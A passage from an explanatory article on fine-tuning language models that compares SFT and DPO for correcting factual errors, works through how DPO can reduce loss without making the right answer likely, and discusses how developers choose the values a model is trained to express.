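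To test the data, the researchers added it to the much larger training sets for a 4-billion-parameter model. The three senior experts then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model with the added SFT examples in 51.3% of judgments and the original in 14.4%, although the new examples made up about 0.1% of the SFT data. Adding the preference pairs as well made little further difference. The experts preferred the model trained on both in 28.0% of judgments and the SFT-only model in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

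The experts' agreement on individual questions was low, and in that last comparison it was close to chance, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the preference pairs. No version of the model was trained on the pairs without the SFT examples, so the study doesn't show what DPO could have done alone. The model trained on the SFT examples also wrote answers more than twice as long as the original's, and longer answers won more often. This may partly reflect a preference for length itself, although the experts did want fuller explanations.

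### When DPO leaves the right answer improbable

DPO can reduce its loss on a pair without making the chosen answer likely, because the loss depends only on how much the relative probability of the two answers has changed since training began. Suppose the model starts by giving "John le Carré" a probability of 0.01% and "Ian Fleming" the rest. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 means that training has multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 148. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47 and the pair is logged as correctly ranked, but the model still names le Carré only 1.5% of the time.

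The chosen answer can even become less likely. Suppose that training moves Fleming from 98% to 20%, Len Deighton from 1.5% to 79.6%, and le Carré from 0.5% to 0.4%. The loss falls to 0.63 because Fleming has dropped much further than le Carré, but all the probability they lost has gone to Deighton.

In a real network, answers share parameters, so a DPO update that makes one answer less likely can also make similar answers less likely, including the chosen one. This could not happen if each name had its own adjustable logit, because DPO would then raise le Carré's logit, lower Fleming's and leave Deighton's alone.

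SFT has an absolute target, since its loss is 9.2 on an answer with a probability of 0.01% and approaches zero only as that probability approaches 100%. Raising the right answer's probability lowers the total probability of the others, so the developer doesn't need to know which wrong answer the model prefers. SFT is therefore the more direct fix whenever a developer has a trustworthy answer that the model almost never gives.

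The drawback of SFT is that the model learns to imitate everything about the example, including its style and any weak reasoning, as the drops in OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 show. But Razin and colleagues found that a short SFT phase is often enough. Once the right answer turns up regularly in samples, training can switch to GRPO or DPO.

### Choosing a remedy

For a factual error such as the one about Fleming, the best choice is SFT on a verified answer, ideally in several phrasings so that the model doesn't just memorize one sentence. A preference pair with "Ian Fleming" as the rejected answer could be used after that. A teacher model can propose corrections in bulk, but someone should check them against a reliable source, because different models make some of the same errors.

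A reasoning failure gives developers more options, since the model can learn a method and reuse it. If the answer can be checked, they can start with easier versions of the problem, then add a teacher's solutions when every answer in a sampled group is wrong, or put candidate solutions in the prompt. ZPPO's results suggest that putting them in the prompt works better for small students, while RSTG shows that a little imitation of the teacher can help if the teacher reliably solves the problem. The two methods have not been compared on the same models and data.

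Contrasting answers about a contested value are easy to produce. Bhatia and colleagues moved a model toward supporting or opposing abortion just by reversing the labels on synthetic pairs. SFT on written examples works better for teaching an even-handed answer, because a pair of one-sided answers doesn't contain one. With either method, the developer still has to decide which answer the model should learn.

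Sencar and colleagues list three policies: present a range of reasonable views, let users choose the perspective, or adopt a stated set of principles. They chose the third and say their data represents those principles rather than the opinions of Muslims in general. The senior experts who developed the principles also supervised the writing of the answers, wrote the test questions and judged the results. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model follows a given standard, but not whether people outside the group would accept it.

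Most developers make such decisions less openly, through the raters they hire and the teacher models they use. The OLMo 3 developers, for instance, removed SFT examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Much of that reasoning came from Chinese models. Whoever sets such a rule decides what counts as an error, so the developer should publish the rule and say who chose it. Sencar and colleagues also left out a small number of examples, because their reviewers could not agree on the right answer. On those questions, the model keeps whatever stance the rest of its training has given it.
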